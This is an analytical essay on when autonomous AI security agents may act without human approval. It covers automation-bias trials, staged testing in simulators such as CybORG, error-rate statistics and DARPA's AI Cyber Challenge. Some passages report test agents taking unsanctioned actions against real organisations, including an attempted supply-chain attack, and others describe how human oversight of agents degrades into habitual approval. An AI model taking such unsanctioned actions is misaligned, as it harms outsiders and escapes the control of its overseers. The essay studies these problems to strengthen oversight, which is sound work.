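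Turner explains that the advice bases the level of human involvement on what could happen if the agent behaved unexpectedly. An organisation decides how much risk it will accept, then chooses whether a person approves actions, watches them or takes no part. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight alongside technically enforced limits. It also wants named people or groups to be responsible for the agent's activity, and real-time monitoring to detect worrying behaviour. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, adds that an agent with more freedom needs stronger controls.

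The consequences of an action cannot alone determine whether a person must approve it, because some high-risk actions are needed before anyone could review them. The practical answer is to divide the response and let the agent carry out only part of it. At the substation, for example, the agent may isolate part of the network but may not touch the protection relays.

The NCSC also suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The earlier calculation favoured more autonomy at night because people answer more slowly then. A company can follow both by testing the agent during the day, while analysts are there to correct it, and giving it more autonomy at night only after it has performed well.

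Oversight requirements set before deployment can prove excessive or inadequate once a system operates at scale, as Cunningham (2026) points out in *AI Agents*, the security company Darktrace's response to the guidance.

### The arithmetic of overload

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful review takes three minutes. Each hour of actions then takes 30 hours to review, so reviewing all of them requires 30 analysts working without pause. Filling those 30 seats day and night takes 5,040 hours a week, or 126 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for leave. A single analyst can review 20 actions an hour, about 3 per cent of the total.

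If the agent waits for that analyst, the backlog grows by 580 requests an hour. After one hour, a new request would wait 29 hours for review. Cunningham's company reports that some intrusions run with ARTEX, an open-source framework that directs teams of attacking agents, went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. At that speed, the attacker would have privileged access before the analyst reached the request that could have stopped the attack.

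If the analyst tries to keep up instead, they have six seconds for each request. That is only enough time to read a server's name and click, so they approve requests by habit.

Few companies would see 600 actions an hour on an ordinary day, but smaller loads cause the same problem. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the load on large organisations at more than 3,000 alerts a day and cites a survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep pace. If an agent proposed one action per alert, reviewing those actions would keep more than six analysts busy around the clock.

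### Experiments on approval by habit

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and discount evidence against it. The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, which sorts suspicious emails that employees report. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it labelled malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had set it.

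The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible reason for it. Analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for those without AI. The false verdict apparently made analysts less careful, even though Bono had told them that about 5 per cent of "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

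Part of that gap may come from the order of the emails. For analysts with the agent, the planted attack was among the later, mostly harmless messages, but for those without it, the attack could appear anywhere. Each analyst also saw only one such email, in one session. Microsoft sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Bono found no comparable effect when the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious. Analysts who saw that verdict agreed with it 54 per cent of the time, while analysts without AI made the same mistake 48 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. That is fair, but people asked to approve containment would be a weak safeguard if they let through about half of the wrong actions, whether or not the AI caused their mistakes.

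A much larger test suggests the same about simpler approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

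The testers were not security analysts, and none of their own projects were at risk. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check. But according to the same article, real users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so we cannot tell from the approval rate how many users read the prompts.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when specialists did work resembling their jobs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI help and abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of them, about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

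Training may also help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on an identification task. The cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice on easy cases were about 60 per cent lower, after adjustment for age, trust in AI and other differences. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

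Research inside working security teams is still scarce, as *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* notes, and it can be hard to interpret. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent more than a year in a security operations centre and built an AI companion for its analysts, who reused the companion's output in over 90 per cent of their closing reports. The researchers connect this with growing trust and better productivity, but the rate could be just as high if the analysts had stopped checking the output. Only a count of the errors they corrected could distinguish between these explanations.

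### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious remedy is to approve whole classes of action in advance, so that people see fewer requests. Yan tested a version of this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action separately. Others first wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

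The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but protection got worse. Participants with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than those who were asked to approve each action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to themselves. They then approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among participants who were asked about every action. Perhaps they assumed that a request that got past their own rules was probably fine, though the study was not designed to test this. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended.

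Security staff know their systems better than Yan's participants knew the assistant, so the result may not fully apply to them. It still suggests that advance approval works only if it settles most cases. If a company answers "ask" for every action, its policy doesn't reduce anyone's workload.

People may review an agent's actions more carefully when they approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of that difference probably reflects taste, since a plan offers more to disagree with. For a security agent, the plan might be to isolate three laptops, reset their owners' passwords and leave the mail server alone. An analyst can judge that plan more easily than six separate prompts.

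Another remedy is to send people only the exceptions. In a response to a US government consultation, Microsoft proposed escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to the Singapore Consensus. Under a rule set out by Yazdinejad and colleagues, the system escalates if a time limit passes, its confidence falls too low, or the estimated risk or effect on outsiders is too high. It must then ask for authorisation or continue with reduced authority.

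Bono's trial supports this for phishing. If analysts handled only the emails that the agent flagged as malicious, they would find 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as analysts without AI. That figure depends on the agent's perfect record on the sample. With an agent that missed a fifth of attacks, the gain was still fivefold, but the share of attacks caught was 70 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without AI. The difference was not statistically reliable, and Bono reads the results as showing no loss of protection, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

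The choice of what counts as an exception therefore matters a great deal. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a triage system called AIDA on 1,247 alerts, including 225 attacks. AIDA missed seven attacks, and in four of them one of its searches for evidence had come back empty. A rule that sent analysts every alert with an empty search would have sent them those four attacks. But AIDA averaged more than one empty search per alert, nearly all on harmless alerts, so the rule would probably also have sent analysts a large share of the harmless ones. The paper rightly insists on considering the number of alerts sent to analysts together with the number of attacks missed.

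Reviewing only exceptions misses the cases in which the agent was confidently wrong, so someone should also review a random sample of the other actions. Sampling measures errors more than it prevents them. If 1 per cent of the 600 hourly actions are wrong, an analyst who reviews 20 an hour at random will find a mistake about once every five hours, during which the agent will make about 30 mistakes. The analyst might sensibly review 15 exceptions and five random cases an hour. Testing would have to establish how many random cases a team needs to review before it can trust the measured error rate.

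A company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors, as Bono and Anthropic did. A program outside the agent would occasionally insert a bad request and discard it if an analyst approved it, so no real machine would be affected. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Staff should know that planted requests exist but not when they will come, and the company should suspend the tests during a real incident.

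Planting errors is a good way to measure analysts' attention, but there is less evidence that it improves their attention. The testers in Anthropic's study knew that someone was evaluating them, and most still approved the dangerous command. If several analysts miss the same planted error, the company should suspect the prompt or the workload before blaming the analysts.

There is better evidence for limiting reviewers' workload. The decline after fifty prompts suggests that attention fades, although the testers who got that far may have been those who clicked fastest. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent proceed without asking, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

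Limiting the number of requests sent to each analyst also shortens the wait. An analyst who needs three minutes per review can in theory handle 20 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 3 minutes at 10 requests an hour, 9 minutes at 15 and 57 minutes at 19. A company that wants quick answers must therefore leave its reviewers idle much of the time, which budget-holders may see as waste. When requests exceed the limit, the system should call in a second person or fall back on milder actions, but never rush the reviews.

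Finally, reviewers need to keep practising the work they review. Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, lists the erosion of analysts' skills among the main risks of AI in security operations. Bono's trial offers limited evidence that recent practice matters. Analysts with no more than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors, probably because junior staff spend more of their time on this kind of work. The days a team works without the agent to prepare for an outage would also keep its reviewers in practice, especially if senior staff take part.

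### Whether a nominal approver is worth keeping

The Cipher Brief article argues that many human reviewers are approvers in name only. Repeating the agent's work makes the agent largely redundant, but a reviewer who doesn't repeat it adds little. Under pressure, the reviewer signs off decisions that nobody has checked, so the organisation accepts the delay without getting the safety. The article recommends that organisations either slow or narrow the system until reviewers can properly check its decisions, or admit that the decisions are autonomous and design the controls accordingly. It does not call for removing people everywhere.

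Anthropic's study strongly supports this view. The automated check blocked 937 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six that it had missed. Using both would have blocked 943 but interrupted every session.

People do not always judge alerts better than AI does. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an incident-response agent on 794 cases. The agent recognised 97 per cent of the real attacks and dismissed 73 per cent of the false alarms. The paper puts experienced analysts under time pressure at 85 to 90 per cent for real attacks and 70 to 80 per cent for false alarms.

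Supporters of a human approver reply that a person is the last check on unforeseen errors. Such errors do happen. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that researchers in a government-backed safety assessment in July 2026 found 19 cases across 10 test runs where agents took actions of their own that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project through its supply chain. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real harm.

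These cases prove that agents do things their owners did not expect, but they do not prove that an approver would have noticed. Anthropic's numbers do not prove the opposite either, because its planted commands were clearly dangerous and an automated check is built to recognise such commands. A reviewer's advantage is knowing things that neither the agent nor the check has been told. For example, an engineer may remember that one of the twenty shop servers also sends the overnight orders to the warehouse. This also answers the Cipher Brief's dilemma, because the engineer can contribute that knowledge without repeating the agent's analysis. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

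The earlier calculation can settle the dispute action by action, with p again the probability of a real attack, C the cost of a wrong action and D the damage done during the wait. Let q be the share of wrong actions that the approver stops, and assume for simplicity that the approver never refuses a justified one. Approval saves (1 − p) × q × C on average and costs p × D, so it is worthwhile when

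q > (p × D) / ((1 − p) × C).

For a laptop with a 5 per cent chance of infection, C was $200 and D, the cost of a twenty-minute wait, was $20,000. The right-hand side is then about 5.3, and since q cannot exceed 1, even a perfect approver would do more harm than good. If the analyst always answers within two minutes, D falls to $2,000 and the approver has to stop at least 53 per cent of wrong isolations. Bono's analysts corrected 46 per cent of the agent's false alarms. Their task was different, but they had more information than most prompts provide.

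For the login server, C was $400,000, and an engineer who takes six minutes to answer allows $60,000 of damage. If there is an even chance that the attack is real, the approver needs to stop only 15 per cent of wrong isolations. A competent engineer with a good prompt should manage that, but someone who approves as readily as Anthropic's testers did would stop slightly too few.

A company should therefore drop the approver for blocking addresses and isolating office laptops, as the critics argue, let the agent act within its caps, and have analysts review exceptions and samples. It should keep the approver for login servers, administrators' accounts and production shutdowns, as the defenders argue, because these requests are rare enough for someone to examine each one properly. When an action could injure people or destroy equipment, a mistake would do so much harm that even a poor approver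 is worth the delay, though the company should still aim for a good one.

An action can also move from one group to the other without anyone changing the policy. If the agent asks twice a week to isolate a server, the engineer will probably look into each request. If a new detector raises that to fifty times a day, the same engineer will start approving requests by habit. The company then needs to reduce the number of requests or admit that the agent is now making the decision.

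## Testing a defender before it may act alone

The case for removing human approval depends on how often the agent is wrong, which an organisation can learn only by testing. It makes sense to start where mistakes harm nobody, and to let the agent act on real machines only when the results justify it.

The idea of tying autonomy to tests is older than today's agents. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, surveyed the field for two research centres, CETaS in Britain and CSET in the United States, and found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use. Most of the experts they consulted saw partial autonomy as a necessary interim step. They suggested defining levels of autonomy, as the car industry does, and attaching testing requirements to each level. They also listed six properties that a system needs before anyone should trust it:

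- adaptability to new threats;
- auditability, meaning a record of its decisions and reasons;
- directability, so that operators can redirect or stop it;
- observability, so that they can see what is happening;
- security against theft and tampering;
- transferability to networks unlike the one it trained on.

Some of this is now out of date, because the 2023 study concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, while many newer defenders are language models. But transferability is still a serious problem. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

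### Six stages

A cautious organisation can take an agent through the stages below. In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data and records the actions it would take, without taking them.

| Stage | What to measure | What justifies moving on | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Attacks recognised; actions proposed on quiet days | Good results on incidents the model cannot have seen in training | Nothing earlier to return to; the builders rework it |
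| Simulated network | Damage and lost service, including the worst runs | It beats both the existing playbook and doing nothing, against several attackers | It fails when the log format or the alerts change |
| Shadow mode | Proposed actions, checked against what investigators find | Acting would have cost less than waiting | Mistakes of a kind the simulation never produced |
| Action with approval | Requests that reviewers reject or change; planted errors they catch | Few justified rejections from reviewers who do catch planted errors | A harmful request that a reviewer approved |
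| Action with reversal | Wrong actions; time to notice and undo them | Staff undo mistakes within the planned time | A reversal that fails or takes too long |
| Action alone within limits | Errors in a random sample; how often the agent reaches its cap | A higher cap, if the sample stays good | A harmful error, drifting accuracy or a changed model |

Each kind of action should go through the stages separately. An agent may block vetted addresses on its own while it is still in shadow mode for actions on servers. AIxCC could test patching on copies of software, but testing containment requires a whole network, with users whose work the agent can interrupt.

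### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, staff give the agent the logs of an old incident and compare its conclusions with what investigators later established. Language models now do this well. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested them on 31 questions about a website defacement and a ransomware attack from a public training exercise. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 93.9 per cent of the points.

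However, the exercise is old, and some models could answer a large share of its questions without opening the logs, presumably because their training data contained the answers. A company should therefore test the agent on its own unpublished incidents, then repeat the test without the logs. If the agent still answers correctly, its results are not evidence that it investigated the incidents.

The replay should also use the company's own log format. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) recorded one simulated ransomware attack in three formats and ran two simple detection programs on each. Both programs detected all five stages of the attack in every format. But when the format split a process and its network connection into separate rows, one program traced only 60 per cent of the stages to the right process or machine, down from 100 per cent. A defender that made this mistake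 could raise the correct alarm and then stop the wrong process.

An archive of incidents contains only attacks, so an agent that isolated every machine would get a perfect score. The test therefore also needs data from ordinary days. A recording also doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent isolates a laptop in the fifth minute, the recording still shows the attacker using it in the sixth, so the test can't show what the attacker would have done instead.

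### How CybORG and the CAGE challenges work

A simulated network reacts to the defender's actions. The best-known simulator for defenders is CybORG, which Australia's defence research agency developed and released openly. The CAGE challenges use it for competitions in which entrants submit defensive "blue" agents to face scripted "red" attackers. In the first two challenges, the blue agent protected a small company network, and in the third a team of agents protected a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023).

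The CAGE 2 network had thirteen computers. Lohn and colleagues say the agent received 62 values showing which machines appeared clean or infected, and chose among 158 actions, such as cleaning a machine or setting up a decoy. The winning agent considered only 36 of those actions.

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how an early challenge scored its entrants. Each faced three red agents, one of which did nothing, for 1,000 episodes (complete runs of the simulation) at each of three lengths. Entrants lost 10 points for every step in which the main operational server was compromised, and a perfect score was 0. The winner averaged −8.09 against the hardest attacker over 100 steps. The paper concludes that on average the server was never compromised, but an average score cannot establish that. If the server were compromised for 20 steps in 2 per cent of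 episodes, this would lower the average score by only 4 points. Anyone deciding whether a defender may act alone should also ask for the results of its worst episodes.

CAGE 4 is larger, with five blue agents that each guard part of a network. Each agent sees only its own part and can send the others one byte per step (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, 2025). It can analyse a machine, deploy a decoy, remove a malicious process, restore a machine or block traffic between zones. Simulated "green" users work throughout and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing email. The blue team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a service.

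These rewards determine what the agent learns. Lohn and colleagues note that an agent told only to keep malware off all systems could succeed by switching them all off. CAGE 4 avoids this by penalising lost service, but Castro and colleagues object that real attackers often compromise systems without disrupting anything. An intruder who quietly copies files would barely affect the score.

The rules can also distort the score. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every request to restore a machine, a penalty that the challenge's reward tables do not list. It accounted for 41 per cent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders. The simulator also discards requests made while an agent is busy but still deducts points for them. When the researchers switched off the other defender's check for whether an agent was busy, its score fell by 146 points,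 although the simulator carried out the same actions as before.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Rice and colleagues reran both standard defenders, which were trained by reinforcement learning. KEEP scored −191 and H-MARL Expert −131, close to their published results. The researchers then kept the attacker's available actions the same but made it escalate faster and concentrate on disruption. The scores fell to −1,116 and −843, roughly six times the usual loss. Chance alone could make the scores of two identical copies of a defender differ by up to 14.9 points over 100 episodes, more than the 4.65 points between first and second place in the competition.

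In 2025, Castro and colleagues tested a team of GPT-4o-mini agents in the same simulator. The team averaged −2,547, far below the −493 averaged by agents trained with reinforcement learning, and took about 104 times as long. Against one attacker, it did worse than no defence. The model was small even for 2025, each test had only two episodes, and the prompt did not explain the scoring, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

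*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four stronger models as incident responders, in 40 episodes each. The models read logs and emails, some containing planted instructions, while a simulated attacker advanced. Whenever they acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45 to 82.5 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such mistakes in the fewest episodes but received the lowest reward, partly because the scoring capped the penalty for wrong actions. All four models are now old, but the same scoring problem could mislead buyers of newer ones.

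In *PocketAgents* (2026), a language-model defender on a small test network contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials, 26 to 76 seconds after its first prompt. That is fast enough to be useful against many intrusions. But every trial included an attack, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would block harmless traffic.

### Why simulation scores carry over poorly

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 25 specialists. It divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The simulated machines, users and attackers may behave unrealistically, and the simulator may present the task to the agent in an unrealistic way.

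Some simulators give the agent information that no real monitoring tool can supply, such as a field that marks a machine as compromised. Many make attacker and defender take turns, whereas a real attacker keeps working while the defender restores a machine. An agent may also learn a quirk of the simulator, or the habits of an attacker who never changes strategy. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) criticises the CybORG simulator for its forced turns and for having too little user activity.

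*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* measured how much user activity affects incident response. The researchers trained two agents in simulation, then ran them on 37 virtual machines with real software, simulated staff and an automated attacker. They also tested five people and a simple rule that responded to every alert. The table gives the average combined cost of the attack and defence with simulated staff at work (lower is better).

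| Defender | Attacker on a direct route | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with errors in its alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing worked better than any automated defender, because the agents kept shutting down or disconnecting machines in response to false alarms. Adding the simulated staff roughly doubled the costs of the rule and of the agent trained without false alarms. The better agent had trained with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each possible attack step, but the rate on the test network was 3.3 per cent. The costs also reflect a company that places a high value on keeping its systems available, and only two or three people faced each attacker.

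False alarms look like a harder problem than changes to the network. Removing some machines made no significant difference, although *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which defenders did much worse on unfamiliar layouts. It probably helped that the agents tested here represented machines by their type and connections rather than by a fixed position in a list.

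Hicks and colleagues report that Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and real hardware, after considerable engineering. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) instead trains its defender directly on a network running real software. It calls this an "operational network" but explains that the network has no real users or attackers. When a supplier makes a similar claim, it is worth checking whether its network had any.

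### Keeping the test contained

A test can itself harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 19 unexpected actions involving real people or organisations that agents took during AISI's own government-backed assessment. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise.

AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards. It had accepted that risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The actions went on for about three days before general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

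AISI warns against generalising from a few events under permissive conditions, but its remedies apply directly to testing defenders. They are to justify any internet access, check that the task is solvable, watch the run live and limit in advance what the agent can reach. A defender under test may have permission to disable accounts, and it could lock out real staff if its copy of the identity system is still connected to the real one.

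Test runs also need to be isolated from one another. Some of AISI's agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. A company that counted such runs as independent trials would overstate its evidence.

### From watching to acting

In shadow mode, the agent proposes actions but doesn't take them, and it faces real false alarms that simulators lack. Its account should be read-only. Analysts should decide each case before they see the agent's proposal, because Bono's trial found that a false verdict can mislead them.

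In the earlier invented example, the agent would propose 12 isolations a day and be right about 2 of them, or 17 per cent. That is above the 1 per cent threshold for laptops, so the company could move on to action with approval there, but below the 40 per cent threshold for the login server. Shadow mode cannot reveal side effects, however, because the agent's proposals are not carried out.

Reviewers may foresee some of these effects in the approval stage. But people often approve requests by habit, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that the agent is good. The company should count the requests that someone investigated, and discount the rest if reviewers miss planted errors.

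When the agent starts acting under supervision, the company can measure how quickly staff reverse a wrong action by having the agent isolate a few healthy test laptops without warning the help desk. If staff need two hours to notice and reconnect the laptops, the agent should go back to asking for approval before it acts, however accurate it is.

Before letting the agent act alone, the company should write down what would make it require human approval for the agent's actions again. By the time something goes wrong, the company may have cut its night shift. Restoring approval would then mean hiring people, so managers will be tempted to explain the error away.

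### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in a fraction r of its actions. If trials are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit on r at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n.

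After 300 trials without an error, the company can therefore claim an error rate of less than about 1 per cent. Even a perfect record in Barnes's 40 episodes would have supported only a claim of less than about 7.5 per cent.

For a busy system, 1 per cent is a weak guarantee. An agent that acts 2,000 times a day could still make up to 20 harmful errors daily. To support a claim of fewer than one a day, the company needs 6,000 trials without a harmful error, or three days' worth of actions. For fewer than one a year, it needs 2.19 million, or three years' worth. At three minutes each, checking them all would take one person more than fifty years of full-time work.

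Trials of rare actions accumulate too slowly. A company that isolates its login server twice a year would need 150 years to collect 300 trials, which is another reason to keep a human approver for that server.

The rule also holds only if the company chose the number of trials in advance and counts every failure. One harmful error in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the company then needs about 474 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1 per cent. Restarting the count after each adjustment makes a pass misleading, even if nobody intends to cheat. If a supplier tests twenty versions that all have a true error rate of 1 per cent, there is roughly a 64 per cent chance that at least one will complete 300 trials without an error. The 300 trials must also be independent, which they are not if the same software update triggered every isolation.

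The limit applies only to cases like those in the test, and an attacker looks for others. Suppose one alert in 100,000 has a feature that makes the agent isolate the wrong server. A random sample of 300 alerts has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, but an attacker who discovers the feature can use it repeatedly. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to devise attacks using records of earlier ones. Those attacks worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628 per cent compared with the standard attacker. Testers should therefore let a skilled attacker choose some of the cases, and report how many attempts it took to make the agent fail.

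Changing the model also weakens the old record, because the trials tested a different system. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times, changing only the random starting values, and the scores ranged from −317 to −190. A supplier's update may change much more than the starting values. After each update, the company should rerun the replays and simulations automatically and return the agent to shadow mode for its riskier actions. It can reasonably let the agent keep blocking vetted addresses in the meantime.

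## How the AI Cyber Challenge tested autonomous finding and patching

Patching is easier to test than containment, and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested it on a large scale. In the final, seven teams' cyber reasoning systems (CRSs) spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in real open-source software without human intervention.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the most detailed account. They read the code of all seven systems, used the official competition database and talked to the organisers and every team. Several of the researchers had built competing systems or worked for the company that ran the competition, so they are not neutral, but they based their descriptions on the submitted code and sent drafts to all seven teams.

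### The final round

Forty-two teams entered the competition, and a 2024 semifinal reduced them to seven. Each finalist then received $2 million to improve its CRS, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that entered one of the systems. After three unscored practice rounds, the scored round began on 26 June 2025.

The organisers sent every CRS the same 53 challenge projects, spread over seven phases. The figure of 53 comes from the official database; *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's own report, gives 55. Five projects lacked a fuzzing harness, a small program that passes test inputs to part of the software, and did not count towards the score. The other 48 came from 24 open-source projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. These included the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and software for medical images, and ranged from about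 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million.

The organisers had planted 63 flaws in this code. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old real flaws, so that an AI model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. The rules also barred a CRS from comparing the challenge code with the public version, because this would have revealed the organisers' changes. A CRS could also score points for a real flaw that nobody had planted, provided it could prove the flaw existed.

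In 16 of the scored challenges, the CRS received a whole program and had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in it. In the other 32, it also received a proposed change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. These tasks imitate the checks a developer might run before releasing a new version and before accepting a contribution. A CRS might have to work on eight challenges at once.

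Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial AI models. If a CRS exceeded either budget, nothing it submitted afterwards counted. The model budget averaged about $940 per challenge. In the semifinal, a CRS had only four hours and $100 of model use for each challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

### What people delegated and what they kept

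Each team installed its CRS in a cloud account before the round. The organisers revoked the team's access to that account when the round opened and restored it only after the round closed, so nobody from the team could restart a program that failed. People were out of the loop for the six days of the round, and the CRS decided which code to examine, how to divide its budget, which crashes pointed to real flaws, how to fix them, and when a patch was good enough to submit.

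The systems had narrow authority, however, and worked only on copies of the software. They could reach the competition's server, approved model providers and the resources they needed to build the code, but not the rest of the internet. The rules allowed a patch to change only C or Java source code, and it could not alter the harness or the project's tests in order to pass. The network restriction was a technical limit, but the organisers enforced the patch rules partly by checking submissions and partly by threatening disqualification.

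People kept control of three decisions that matter a great deal outside a competition:

- Release: the systems sent their patches to the competition's server, and no patch reached a user through the competition itself.
- Disclosure: the real flaws went to the projects' maintainers, as DARPA announced with the results. Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the competition, did this together with two organisations that specialise in open-source security. They contacted each maintainer privately, supplied the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and advice on a fix, and kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.
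- Final judgement: experts reviewed the patches after the round, because a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

People had also done much of the preparation by writing the harnesses and each project's build scripts, mostly for OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems among the steps towards full autonomy that the competition left for later. A company whose software has no harnesses would therefore have to write them before it could expect similar performance.

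The final also tested each patch alone, against the original code, and nobody tested a CRS's patches together. Two patches that work separately may conflict when a maintainer accepts both. DARPA therefore delegated the authority to propose individual patches. Proposing them is still a substantial task, since a person would need days or weeks to find, prove and fix some of these flaws.

### How the scoring worked

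DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the points for each of the four kinds of submission a CRS could make. The table refers to static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it and report possible flaws. The organisers sent out 13 such reports, 5 of which were deliberately wrong.

| Submission | What the CRS sends | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | An input that reliably makes the program fail | 2, falling to 1 by the deadline |
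| Patch | A change to the source code that removes the flaw | 6, falling to 3 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether a static-analysis report is correct | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| Bundle | A statement that a PoV, a patch or a report concern the same flaw | Up to 7; a wrong link costs as much as a correct one would earn |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the points reflect how much of a developer's time each submission saves, so a patch, which offers a solution, earns more than a PoV, which only demonstrates the problem. A bundle earns half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus up to 3 points if it also correctly includes one of the organisers' reports. A CRS that could find, prove, patch and link a flaw instantly would earn 2 points for the PoV, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle, or 12 in total without such a report.

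Speed affected the value of each submission except the bundle, which a CRS could revise freely until the deadline. The multiplier was

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time).

Six hours into a 12-hour challenge, this gives 0.75, so a correct patch earned 4.5 points instead of 6. The pressure to submit quickly was moderate. A CRS that took an extra hour to test a patch lost only a quarter of a point, and a patch submitted in the last minute still earned more than a PoV submitted immediately.

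The sum of these points for each challenge was then multiplied by an accuracy factor. The scoring guide confirms the formula:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones. At r = 0.9 the CRS lost a hundredth of 1 per cent of its points. At 0.5 it lost about 6 per cent, at 0.25 about 32 per cent and at 0.1 about 66 per cent.

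A second PoV for the same flaw did not affect r. Neither did a patch that compiled but failed the project's tests, which DARPA allowed because developers normally submit a change, see which automatic tests fail and try again. But a PoV that did not reproduce the crash counted as inaccurate, as did a patch that fixed no known flaw. A correct but redundant patch also counted as inaccurate, because a maintainer has no use for two fixes to one problem.

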